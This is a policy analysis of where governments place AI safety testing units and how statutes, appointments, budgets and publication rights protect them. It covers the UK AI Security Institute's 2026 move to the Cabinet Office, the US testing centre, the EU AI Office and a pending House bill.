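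Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser and science minister, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister. The Taskforce reports to both Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and the country's most senior civil servant, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who also leads it. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that the government appointed Ilott to run it in August. The official who founded AISI's team and then oversaw both AISI and AI promotion now runs the promotional body. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* warns that these reporting lines could produce overlapping centres of influence unless the government specifies who controls the Taskforce's budget, staff and final decisions.

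AISI's position is less clear than the Taskforce's. According to the fact sheet of 22 July, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. According to the press release of 24 July and Markson (2026), *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*, it moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The two bodies overlap, but in the new office AISI would be in the same organisation as the prime minister's staff. Ministers did not explain in either announcement whether AISI would answer to the Taskforce or work alongside it. In late November, four months after Burnham had abolished DSIT, AISI's website still described it as part of that department, though the page may have been out of date.

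Narayan now holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, which has the broadest duty to increase economic growth. He attends cabinet without being a full member, and senior ministers in both departments control the money. Before the July reorganisation he was a junior minister at DSIT, responsible for AI opportunities, semiconductors and AISI, so one minister already oversaw both the promotion of AI and the analysis of its risks.

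In September Leung gave up her full-time posts as the prime minister's adviser and AISI's chief technology officer, citing personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The new pair of roles probably creates a milder conflict of interest than the old one. As chief technology officer she had helped build and run the research, and as the prime minister's adviser she had worked on growth. Narayan credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has marked out for data centres. A vice-chair is further from the daily testing, and a security adviser works on risk. She may now be the most direct channel for AISI's findings to reach the Taskforce, but promoters could also use that channel to learn early about a finding they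 dislike.

### Influence at the centre

Supporters of the move can argue that warnings are useless if they never get beyond a mid-ranking ministry. AISI spends £66 million a year, about 0.5% of DSIT's £13.9 billion budget for 2025–26. DSIT's secretary of state also had to think about universities, research councils and online safety. Since July, AISI's minister has attended cabinet, and in November the prime minister quoted AISI's directors to a parliamentary committee.

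The autumn dispute over access to American models gives this argument some support. In September, journalists reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The following month Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and said that conversations with the Americans made him confident about future access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A research institute could hardly have persuaded the White House by itself. But the technology secretary also sat in cabinet before July and could have had the same conversations, so the episode is stronger evidence for ministerial backing than for housing AISI in a particular part of government.

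AISI also had influence before it moved. Geoffrey Irving, its departing chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* in June 2026 that staff had "lots of access to very senior government decision makers". He had seen technical research inform important policy choices, and thought that working inside government had in many ways become easier, because teams that produced results won more freedom to do things differently. Irving was also using the article to recruit his successor, which gave him a reason to be positive. But a letter that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, wrote to business leaders about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 supports his account.

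A unit at the centre of government can also lack influence. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, an article for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop recalls that the Government Digital Service struggled to change how departments used technology when it was part of the Cabinet Office. Departments have their own budgets and can ignore a small central unit unless the prime minister takes a personal interest.

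### Contact with promotion

Critics could argue that AISI's move to the Cabinet Office creates conflicts of interest, because other AI work moved with it. The Cabinet Office now leads the adoption of AI across the civil service, so it is a large potential customer of the companies whose models AISI tests. If AISI found that a model was easy to turn against its users, that could delay the department's adoption programme. The Cabinet Office also shares the governance of the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, as Raconteur reported. This second conflict is smaller, since AISI's best-known tests concern American models.

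Technology companies welcomed the AI minister's promotion for commercial reasons. Mark Boost, who runs the cloud computing company Civo, expected a minister in cabinet to speed up national AI infrastructure and give British companies "proactive backing", according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. When the minister's supporters judge him by progress on data centres, AISI's findings can easily get in the way of his success. But Narayan has publicly acknowledged that the risks are real, and nothing suggests that he has tried to soften a finding.

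Nearly all of this contact already existed in DSIT. Burnham moved the analysts and many of the promoters together, so they are about as close as before. Once he had decided to break up DSIT, the obvious alternative was to send AISI to the business department along with science and innovation. That would have been worse, because AISI would have answered to the minister responsible for investment and trade.

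The July announcements did not say whether AISI will sit beside the AI Taskforce or under it, and the answer could change how well insulated the analysts are. If AISI sits beside the Taskforce, a dispute between them has to go to Narayan or Romeo. Both outrank the director general who could settle it in 2025, so the analysts would be modestly better insulated. If AISI sits under the Taskforce, Ilott can settle the dispute, as before, but the analysts would be formally subordinate to a body whose announced purpose is growth. That would be a weaker position than they held in DSIT, where the director general's duties covered both sides equally.

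AISI's letter of November 2026 is not enough to judge the new arrangement, because it supported an agreement that Burnham already wanted. A finding against a model the Cabinet Office had already bought for its own staff would be a better test.

### The cost of moving

Hogarth, who still chairs AISI, opposed the abolition of DSIT before Burnham had confirmed it. "Reorgs like this basically distract departments for a year," he wrote in a post quoted in Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026). According to Raconteur, he also warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Matt Clifford, who had advised Sunak and Keir Starmer on AI, called the plan a big mistake that would take up the time of the most senior science and technology officials.

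The mechanism is plausible, although both men had helped to build the arrangements that Burnham was dismantling and so were likely to dislike the change. When a team changes department, officials have to align salaries, replace IT systems and work out who approves what, and staff spend months unsure of their jobs. The Institute for Government estimates that a new department costs at least £15 million directly and much more in lost productivity. Dunlop writes that the total can reach hundreds of millions of pounds.

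AISI is more exposed than most teams to administrative delays because its technical staff can easily leave. In 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce described such researchers as some of the hardest people in the world to hire, and AI companies have become richer since. If approval of a single salary is delayed, AISI can lose a specialist it took a year to find.

There is little evidence that the July changes drove AISI's staff away. Irving had announced his departure before the reorganisation and gave family reasons. Leung cited personal circumstances and kept a part-time role. AISI's leadership had also changed in 2025, when AISI did not move department. A former head of AI at GCHQ replaced Ilott as interim director when Ilott was promoted, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By November 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete, another former AI adviser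 to a prime minister, and AISI said it had more than 100 technical staff. That total does not show whether the most experienced people stayed. A proper test would compare resignations in the year before the move with those in the year after, which does not end until July 2027.

Units at the centre may also have to move again sooner than others, because new prime ministers like to rearrange their own offices. When Burnham announced AISI's move towards the centre, he also sent several other units out of the Cabinet Office to slim it down. One was the Investment Security Unit, which screens company takeovers for threats to national security. It began in the business department, moved to the Cabinet Office in 2023 and has now returned to the business department, which also has to attract investment.

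### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has put promotion and supervision of AI closer together than Britain has. In January 2024 it created the AI Office by its own decision, inside the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology. This directorate-general, the equivalent of a ministry, also funds digital research and encourages companies to adopt new technology. In its negotiating position of June 2023, the European Parliament had proposed an AI Office that would be an independent EU body with its own legal personality, but the final law, the AI Act, left the office inside the Commission.

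In May 2024 the Commission announced a structure of five units under one director. The AI safety unit identifies the dangers of the most capable models and develops ways to test for them. Another unit handles regulation and compliance, including investigations. The other three have largely promotional tasks: they fund research on AI and robotics, help businesses adopt AI, and look for beneficial uses in fields such as weather forecasting and cancer diagnosis.

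A disagreement between the safety unit and the unit that courts businesses can therefore end with the office's director, who ranks below both the head of the directorate-general and the commissioner above them. By this measure, the EU's analysts are less insulated than AISI was in DSIT, but the office's legal powers make them less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

Nobody in the AI Office can decide a major penalty alone, because the European Commission's 27 commissioners impose fines collectively, after other directorates-general have had a chance to comment. The AI Act also provides for a panel of scientific experts who must be independent of AI developers. They can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model, but the Commission selects them and does not have to act on their alerts.

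These checks apply mainly to cases that have already become serious. They offer less protection earlier, when an official decides which model to test first, how many weeks to spend on it, or whether to re-examine an ambiguous result. A director who receives a worrying test result two days before the launch of an AI investment programme has to manage both. The combined structure does give the safety unit access to engineers and industry contacts that a small separate body would struggle to acquire. An internal rule that lets the safety unit finalise its findings before the promotional units see them would keep most of these advantages.

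### Six institutes and their hosts

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, India and Australia have placed their institutes in or near bodies that promote AI. Governments often move such units, so the last column of the table gives the date of each arrangement.

| Country | Host body | Promotional duties of the host or its parent | Legal basis | Arrangement dates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | The agency promotes digital skills and business use of IT; the ministry promotes the AI industry | Government decision; the agency has a statute but the institute does not | February 2024 |
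| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a public laboratory in the science ministry's field | The laboratory develops technology for industry; the ministry promotes AI | AI Basic Act, which allows the science minister to operate a safety institute | November 2024; Act in force January 2026 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | The university has none comparable; a public funder, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, develops the digital industry | Government designation | May 2024 |
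| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a ministry | The ministry promotes innovation, investment and AI adoption | Government decision | November 2024 |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | The mission funds computing power, start-ups and AI applications | Government programme | January 2025 |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | The department supports industry growth and AI adoption | Government decision | November 2025 |

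Only South Korea's institute is based on a statute written for AI, and even that law allows but does not require the minister to run an institute. The other governments could close or move theirs by administrative decision.

Governments had a practical reason to choose ministries of industry and technology, which already employed computer scientists, knew the companies and had research budgets. In 2024 an environment or justice ministry would have had to start from nothing, as Hogarth almost did. The choice of host also affects who speaks for the institute. When Australia agreed to share research with AISI, its minister for industry, innovation and science, Tim Ayres, presented the agreement as a way to keep AI safe while continuing "to explore the opportunities it presents", according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. This is a reasonable position for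 a government, and Ayres's job includes both tasks.

Singapore and South Korea keep their analysts a step further from ministers, in a university or a public laboratory, where researchers build careers on published work and do not need a minister's approval for promotion. This protection is incomplete because a ministry or agency that promotes technology still supplies much of the money and can decline to renew it. India's institute spreads its research across a network of universities and other partners outside the ministry, but the mission still chooses the projects.

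Japan's AI institute sits under the industry ministry, which also housed the nuclear safety agency before the Fukushima disaster. The precedent is uncomfortable, but the comparison is imperfect because the AI institute licenses nothing, belongs to an agency outside the ministry proper, and works with the Cabinet Office and several other ministries. Those other ministries can notice if the industry ministry starts to steer the institute's work.

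### Features that matter more than the host's name

A host's name is a poor guide to how independent its analysts are. The British Cabinet Office, which sounds more neutral than an industry ministry, now runs AI strategy and AI adoption. A university may rely on a single agency that promotes AI for its grant. An industry ministry could protect its analysts better than either if it let them report separately to its top official and kept its investment team away from their drafts.

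The rank of the most junior official responsible for both risk analysis and AI promotion seems to matter most, because it determines how easily promoters can win an argument without anyone noticing. Britain's AISI stayed in the same ministry between November 2023 and July 2026, but the rank of this official changed, and by August 2025 it was director general.

Control of drafts matters almost as much as having a high-ranking arbiter. If a press officer can delay a report until after the model goes on sale, the arbiter has nothing left to decide. The analysts need to settle their findings before promoters see them, and to record any changes that outsiders request.

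The minister's targets are harder to change, because almost every minister wants growth. A government can at least avoid putting the same person in charge of both the investment figures and the warnings. Britain could do this without another reorganisation by leaving AISI in the Cabinet Office and having its directors report to a minister there who has no post in the business department and no responsibility for the AI Taskforce. This would require a letter from the prime minister.

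## How law, appointments and budgets protect an analysis unit

The next prime minister could withdraw such a letter without anyone's approval. A legislature can protect analysts for longer by passing a founding statute, defining their duty, limiting who can dismiss their head, fixing the head's term, funding the unit for several years or giving it a right to publish. Each protection blocks a particular kind of interference, but each can be circumvented. The American testing centre has had almost none of these protections.

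### The American centre from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Gina Raimondo, President Joe Biden's commerce secretary, put the original US AI Safety Institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), her department's measurement laboratory. Congress did not vote on creating it. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models, and later that year it published joint test results with its British counterpart.

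Trump kept the institute when he returned to office in January 2025. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as AI help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and gave it the new task of opposing foreign regulation. The administration did not need anyone's consent to change the institute's mandate or to rename it twice.

The centre's leadership changed even faster. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became director and lost the job within days. The Associated Press reports that he was fired, while the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House abruptly asked him to resign (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, in Hindustan Times). Some officials, speaking anonymously, thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months.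 The Commerce Department confirmed that he had left but did not explain why (*Who is Arvind Raman?*, Financial Express). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations. The only detailed explanation comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Journal in June. They said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, had told the centre to halt its public assessments while agencies carried out Trump's June executive order. They also said that the White House had made the centre take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman said on the record that the whole administration was working closely together, without confirming or denying the instruction. The halt was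 supposed to be temporary, but the centre was still not publishing five months later.

The accounts of the centre's new reporting lines are also anonymous. In October a White House official told The Information, a technology news site, that the three senior officials due to move would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce official told the same site, as CNA relayed, that Lutnick himself had invited the two men six months earlier to help run the centre. Control probably is moving towards the White House, because these two officials and the former officials who spoke to the Associated Press all describe that shift despite having different interests. It is unclear whether the three officials have formally changed employer. None of the accounts includes an example of the White House altering a finding.

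The administration says the move is needed for coordination. The White House official said problems working with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders should be closer to where the president's staff make decisions on AI. This argument is reasonable, because a test of whether a model can attack a power grid concerns intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the Energy Department, and a small office in NIST cannot give any of them instructions.

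There is some reason to hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre more money. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, and a presidential adviser can press for a larger budget more effectively than the head of a laboratory can. But the Associated Press still put the budget at $10 million in November, about an eighth of AISI's, and the White House's growing involvement coincided with the end of public reports. Outsiders cannot tell whether the centre has gained influence in private.

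### Two fiscal watchdogs

Governments had a similar problem with budget forecasts long before AI. A finance minister benefits from an optimistic forecast, much as an agency that promotes AI benefits from a reassuring safety test. Britain and the United States responded by creating forecasting bodies with legal protection. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts for British budgets, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives Congress estimates of what its bills would cost.

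| Protection | OBR | CBO | CAISSI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Act of 2011 | Act of 1974 | None |
| Duty | Forecast the public finances at least twice a year | Estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves | Whatever the commerce secretary assigns |
| Appointment of head | Chancellor, with the consent of a House of Commons committee | Leaders of the two houses of Congress | Commerce secretary |
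| Removal of head | Chancellor, with the same committee's consent | Either house, by resolution | At will |
| Term | Up to five years, renewable once | Four years, renewable | None |
| Money | Multi-year budget from the Treasury, on a separate line | Annual vote in Congress | Annual vote in Congress, inside Commerce's budget |
| Publication | Compulsory | Routine | Optional, and halted since June |

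Anyone can check a forecast of government borrowing a year later, which gives the OBR and CBO public track records. An AI unit has no such record for rare disasters, so it depends more on its legal protections.

### Founding statute and duty

A founding statute stops a minister from closing or renaming a unit on their own. George Osborne set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) without one in May 2010, within days of becoming chancellor. Its first forecasters worked inside the Treasury, and critics soon questioned their independence. Parliament passed the OBR's statute in March 2011, ten months after the office opened, while the American AI centre has operated for three years without one.

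A government can bypass a statute by keeping the body it created and giving that body's work to someone else. Some officials complained to the Journal that Trump's June order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. A national security memo from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not the centre. A statute that only created the centre would not have prevented either decision.

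A defined duty to produce certain analyses protects the work itself, especially if the duty applies automatically. When a full committee of Congress approves a bill, the CBO has to estimate its cost, even if the majority does not want an estimate. A similar duty for AI would require the unit to test every model above a certain level of capability within a set time, so a minister could not exempt a favoured company's model.

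Governments can still avoid scrutiny through the way they word a legal duty. The OBR has complete discretion over how it does its work, but its statute forbids it to examine alternatives to the government's policies. It can warn that a budget will raise debt but cannot compare that budget with a cheaper one. An AI unit under the same rule could report that a model was dangerous, but not whether a month's delay would make it safer.

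### Appointment, removal and term

Anyone who can dismiss a unit's head can influence its findings without editing them, because dismissing one head warns every later one. To remove the OBR's chair, a British chancellor must first get the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. The governing party usually has a majority on the committee, so a determined chancellor could probably get that consent, but only after a public argument about the reasons.

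The president has no power over the CBO's director, but either house of Congress can remove the director without the other's agreement. The director therefore has no legal protection against the legislators whose bills the CBO examines. Neither house has ever removed a director, probably in part because the parties expect to alternate in the majority and each wants credible estimates of the other's bills.

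Rules on dismissal do not cover resignations. Richard Hughes resigned as chair of the OBR in December 2025, after the OBR accidentally put its budget forecast online before the chancellor's speech. That error was serious, but a minister could, without the committee's consent, use a smaller one to press an unwelcome chair to resign. In the American case, it made no practical difference to the director who left in April whether they were fired or asked to resign, but the distinction would matter a great deal if the law restricted dismissals.

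A government can also avoid appointment rules by leaving the post vacant. An acting director has less authority to resist pressure because the government can name a permanent replacement at any time. Raman also runs NIST, the centre's parent organisation, so the centre no longer has a separate director who could take a dispute to the head of NIST.

A fixed term protects the head when a new government arrives, but only if the law also limits removal. Erika McEntarfer began a four-year term as head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2024. President Donald Trump dismissed her in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures, which he called rigged without offering evidence. The law set the length of her term but did not prevent him from ending it early.

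Renewable terms create another weakness, because a head who wants reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides on it. Congress avoided this problem at the Government Accountability Office by giving its head a single 15-year term. That is probably too long for a field where technical knowledge dates quickly. A single term of five or six years would also remove the incentive to please and would still outlast one presidential term.

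### Money

Politicians can punish a unit for its findings each time they set its budget, and a multi-year budget removes most of those opportunities. The OBR's separate budget line also helps, because a chancellor would have to make any cut to it in public. The American centre received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Congress appropriated "up to" that amount for 2026, so the department could spend less. Flat funding weakened the centre even without a cut, because its tests were growing in number and difficulty.

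Kratsios told the House hearing that the experts who can test these models could easily earn more in private companies. A one-year budget makes hiring them even harder, because the centre cannot promise recruits that their posts will still exist the following year.

A legislature can also close a body by ending its funding, without repealing its statute. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science and technology since the 1970s. The office closed that September, though its founding statute is still in force.

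The CBO depends on the same annual votes and has survived, even though its estimates regularly annoy the majority. Members of Congress need those estimates to pass their own budgets, which protects the CBO at least as well as the law does. The American AI centre has begun to gain similar support from AI companies. In June, OpenAI called for the centre to have more money and responsibilities, and the Journal's sources said that the company had urged officials to preserve the centre's power. Such support helps in a budget fight, but a unit that relies on it has a reason not to offend the companies it tests.

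### The right to publish

A right to publish stops a superior from suppressing an unwelcome finding. The OBR's statute requires it to publish its reports and lay them before Parliament. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then chancellor, got round this requirement by announcing £45 billion of tax cuts without asking for a forecast to accompany them. The OBR had given him a draft on his first day in office and had offered to update it. Investors sold British government bonds, partly because they had no independent estimate of the cost, and Kwarteng lost his job within weeks.

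In 2024, Parliament required the Office for Budget Responsibility to produce an assessment whenever a chancellor announces very large tax or spending measures without requesting a forecast, except in emergencies. An equivalent duty for an AI analysis unit would be to publish an assessment whenever a company releases a powerful model, even if no minister has asked for one.

In 2025, Republicans in the US Senate avoided the CBO's usual method by measuring the cost of a large tax bill against a baseline that assumed expiring tax cuts would continue. On that basis the bill appeared to save money. The CBO also published its usual estimate, which showed that the bill would add more than $3 trillion to deficits over ten years. The senators still used the more flattering figure, but the CBO's freedom to publish let the public see both. An AI unit might similarly be asked to test a model only with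 its safeguards switched on, and could respond by also publishing results with them off.

The American centre was allowed but not required to publish, and officials could withdraw that permission with a single instruction. A legal deadline would have forced them to either allow the report's publication or break the law. Governments can also keep results secret by moving tests into classified settings, so a duty to publish needs a clear rule about what officials may withhold.

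### How far American law allows independence from the president

The British Parliament can protect any official from dismissal, but the US Constitution limits Congress's power to do the same for executive branch officials. In February 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14215, which tightened his control over independent regulatory agencies, which Congress had designed to be partly free of presidential control. The order requires these agencies to submit important draft rules to the White House for review and lets his budget director adjust their spending within the law. It also forbids executive branch employees to adopt legal interpretations that contradict the president's or the attorney general's. The Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy are exempt. The order changed little for the AI centre, which already answered to a cabinet secretary, but it would give the White House considerable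 influence over a new independent regulatory agency.

The following month Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition regulator. By law he could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he accused them of none of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional. It also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protections.

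Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who exercise it, and that voters then know whom to blame. He added that protecting an agency from the president often makes it more obedient to Congress. The Congressional Budget Office is a partial example, since it works for Congress and either house can dismiss its director.

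An analysis unit might fall outside the ruling. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them, but CAISI does none of these. Roberts acknowledged that some offices created by Congress may have no executive power, and he cited an earlier case on powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Testing a model with the company's consent and reporting the result seems to closely resemble such a power.

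This argument could easily fail, however. The Court declined to define the limits of executive power, and the earlier case concerned work that assists Congress. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies whose protections were now in doubt, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). That board investigates accidents at chemical plants and makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone, so it closely resembles an AI analysis unit. If the president can dismiss its members at will, he can probably dismiss the head of an AI unit in the executive branch too.

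Congress therefore has to choose between giving the unit more power and protecting its head from dismissal. If the unit could force companies to hand over models or delay a release, it would look more like the FTC, and a president could dismiss its head more easily. A purely advisory unit has a better claim to independence but depends on companies' cooperation.

A director's protection from removal may also depend on rank. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court has twice let Congress restrict the removal of certain "inferior officers", who are appointed by a department head and work under a more senior official. A director appointed by the commerce secretary might qualify, but the justices in *Slaughter* did not say whether those older decisions still stand. *A President Unbound*, an article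 in the California Law Review, argues that the ruling effectively overruled other cases as well as *Humphrey's Executor*. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Court had cited no exception for the rules that protect ordinary civil servants from arbitrary dismissal. If later courts apply the ruling to those rules, the unit's testers could lose protection too.

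The Federal Reserve is the clearest exception. The Congressional Research Service reads a companion case, *Trump v. Cook*, as upholding job protection for Federal Reserve governors, but the National Law Review article says the Court has not settled the matter. Either way, the exception depends on the history of America's early national banks, which an AI unit does not share.

Congress can also require Senate approval of appointments and set general procedural rules for how agencies do their work, which the Supreme Court has never questioned, according to the Congressional Research Service. A duty to publish within 60 days, for example, would probably be easier to defend in court than a ban on dismissing the director. A president may still ignore a procedure. Federal law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, an official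 who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving notice. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

Congress could also put the analysts in the legislative branch, alongside the Congressional Budget Office, where the president could not dismiss them. They could test and advise but not enforce, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress may not give executive power to an official it can remove. They would also need a way to get secret intelligence from agencies that work for the president.

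### The House bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June 2026, with a Democrat among his co-sponsors. A week later the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0. The text it considered, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The centre would measure risks from AI to national and economic security and test models under voluntary agreements with their developers, but it would have no power to regulate.

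The bill would have prevented some of the changes to the centre's name and mandate. If it were enacted, a commerce secretary could not abolish the centre or remove its duty to measure risk. But the bill also lists support for "continued leadership in the United States" in AI research and development among the centre's activities. This would make promotion a statutory task and place the conflict of interest inside the centre as well as in the department above it.

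Under the bill, the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The bill would not have kept the director who left in April in the job, or prevented Fall's resignation. It requires the secretary to appoint the first director within three months but sets no deadline for replacing one, so it would not have prevented the long vacancy either.

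The halt in publication could also have happened under the bill. The director "may" publish evaluations, subject to NIST's internal review. This would give the director a legal basis for publishing, but a director who published against the White House's wishes could be dismissed immediately. Companies could also block some disclosures, because the centre would need a company's consent to release information the company had given it. The bill does not make clear whether this covers results that testers obtain from a company's model.

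The bill would do little to stop the reported move towards the White House. It places the centre in NIST by law, so a president could not formally transfer the whole body without Congress. But it does not bar individual officials from working at the White House or reporting there informally. It expressly allows the director to send assessments straight to the National Security Council and to Kratsios's office, which is a sensible way to get findings to people who can use them. To also protect the analysts, Congress could require the centre to finalise an assessment before sending it and to give the same text to the committees that oversee it.

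The text authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the current budget, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year. The arrangement would expire five years after enactment. Obernolte called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap of 15 on the technical experts the centre could hire outside normal pay rules.

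The bill then stalled. PolicyRisk's legislative tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, still listed it as in committee in late August. Meanwhile, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would also write the centre into law and have it certify the private auditors who check AI companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. On 24 November Obernolte still hoped the House would pass an AI bill from the summer before the new Congress met on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That bill, apparently the FRONTIER Act, would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

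At the start of December 2026 the centre still had no statute of its own, and the broader bill had tied the centre's future to a dispute about state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, a member of the incoming Democratic leadership, would reject a bill that prevents states from going further than federal rules. Trahan has outlined a compromise that would keep stricter state laws, but its text had not appeared by late November.

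Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, has said that she would have supported the $100 million. Her party could also add a duty to publish and a fixed term for the director, but it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

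## Councils and task forces that report to the head of government

A president or prime minister can create a council without waiting for the legislature. They usually do so because several departments each have part of the relevant information and none can give the others orders. An intelligence agency may know which hackers want a new model, while the energy department knows which power stations the hackers could attack and the commerce department knows what a delay would cost the developer. A council brings these claims together for the head of government, but the people who make them also bring their own interests.

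### How a national security council works

Congress created the American National Security Council (NSC) in 1947, and many other countries have copied it. The president chairs it. Its members include the vice president and the secretaries of state, defence, energy and the treasury, and the heads of the intelligence community and the armed forces attend as advisers. The national security adviser, whom the president appoints without the Senate's consent, runs the council's staff. The staff work in directorates, some for regions such as Asia and others for subjects such as cybersecurity. Many are on loan from departments and go back after a year or two.

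Most presidents since 1989 have used three levels of committee below the full council. Officials of about assistant-secretary rank meet first, then the deputy heads of departments, then the cabinet members without the president. The staff ask departments for papers, set the agendas and write up the conclusions. A question normally goes up a level only when officials cannot agree on it. This saves the president's time, but it also means he hears mostly about disagreements that somebody was willing to keep pursuing.

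### A dispute over a model's release

Suppose an American company plans to publish the weights of a new model in eight weeks. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once they are public the company cannot take them back. An intelligence agency believes the model could help criminals break into the computers that control power stations. The commerce department wants the release to go ahead because a foreign rival will soon offer something similar.

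In the first week the agency's director writes to the national security adviser, who has to choose a directorate to handle the matter. The cybersecurity staff would probably ask how to prevent attacks, and the technology staff how to keep American models in use abroad, so her choice determines which question every later paper will address. She chooses the cybersecurity staff, who ask the agency what the model can do, the commerce department what a delay would cost, and the energy department how many power stations use the vulnerable equipment.

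The working-level committee meets in the third week and discovers that the departments are relying on different tests. The agency's own hackers broke in using the model. The commerce department cites the company's test, in which people without training tried and failed. Both results can be right, since the testers had different levels of skill. The officials would like a third test, with moderately skilled users, but the government's testing centre cannot start one for a month. They agree that the energy department should warn the power companies at once, so that question does not go to a higher level.

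By the fifth week, the deputies disagree only about how long the delay should be. The agency wants 90 days and the commerce department would accept 30. The cabinet members settle on 45, and the president approves a paper recommending a "short, targeted delay". He may have no clear legal power to impose one, so an official phones the company to ask for the delay.

The council usefully assigned questions to the departments best placed to answer them, exposed the difference between the two tests and forced a decision before the release date. But it never found out whether a moderately skilled criminal could carry out the attack. The 45-day figure came from bargaining and was not based on how long the repairs would take. If the power companies need four months from the warning in the third week, the government will have secured a delay that still leaves many power stations vulnerable on the day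 of release.

Britain's decisions about Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, show what a council gains from a competent technical agency. In January 2020 the British National Security Council agreed to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the country's 5G mobile networks. The council had advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, whose experts oversaw a laboratory that inspected Huawei's code. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The centre then reassessed the company's equipment, and in July the council banned new purchases and ordered operators to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. The technical finding only partly explains the reversal, because Washington and Conservative members of Parliament were also pressing for a ban, but it gave ministers a specific reason to change their minds that officials arguing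 from departmental positions could not have supplied.

### Departmental interests and agreed papers

Rufus Miles, an American budget official, predicted that a colleague who criticised a certain agency would defend it as soon as he took a job there. His prediction led to the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit", which describes most council meetings. A commerce secretary who gives way on a release has to explain it to companies and her own staff the next day, and an intelligence chief who plays down a threat will be blamed if an attack follows. Each may also believe everything in their department's paper, since the department chose the evidence.

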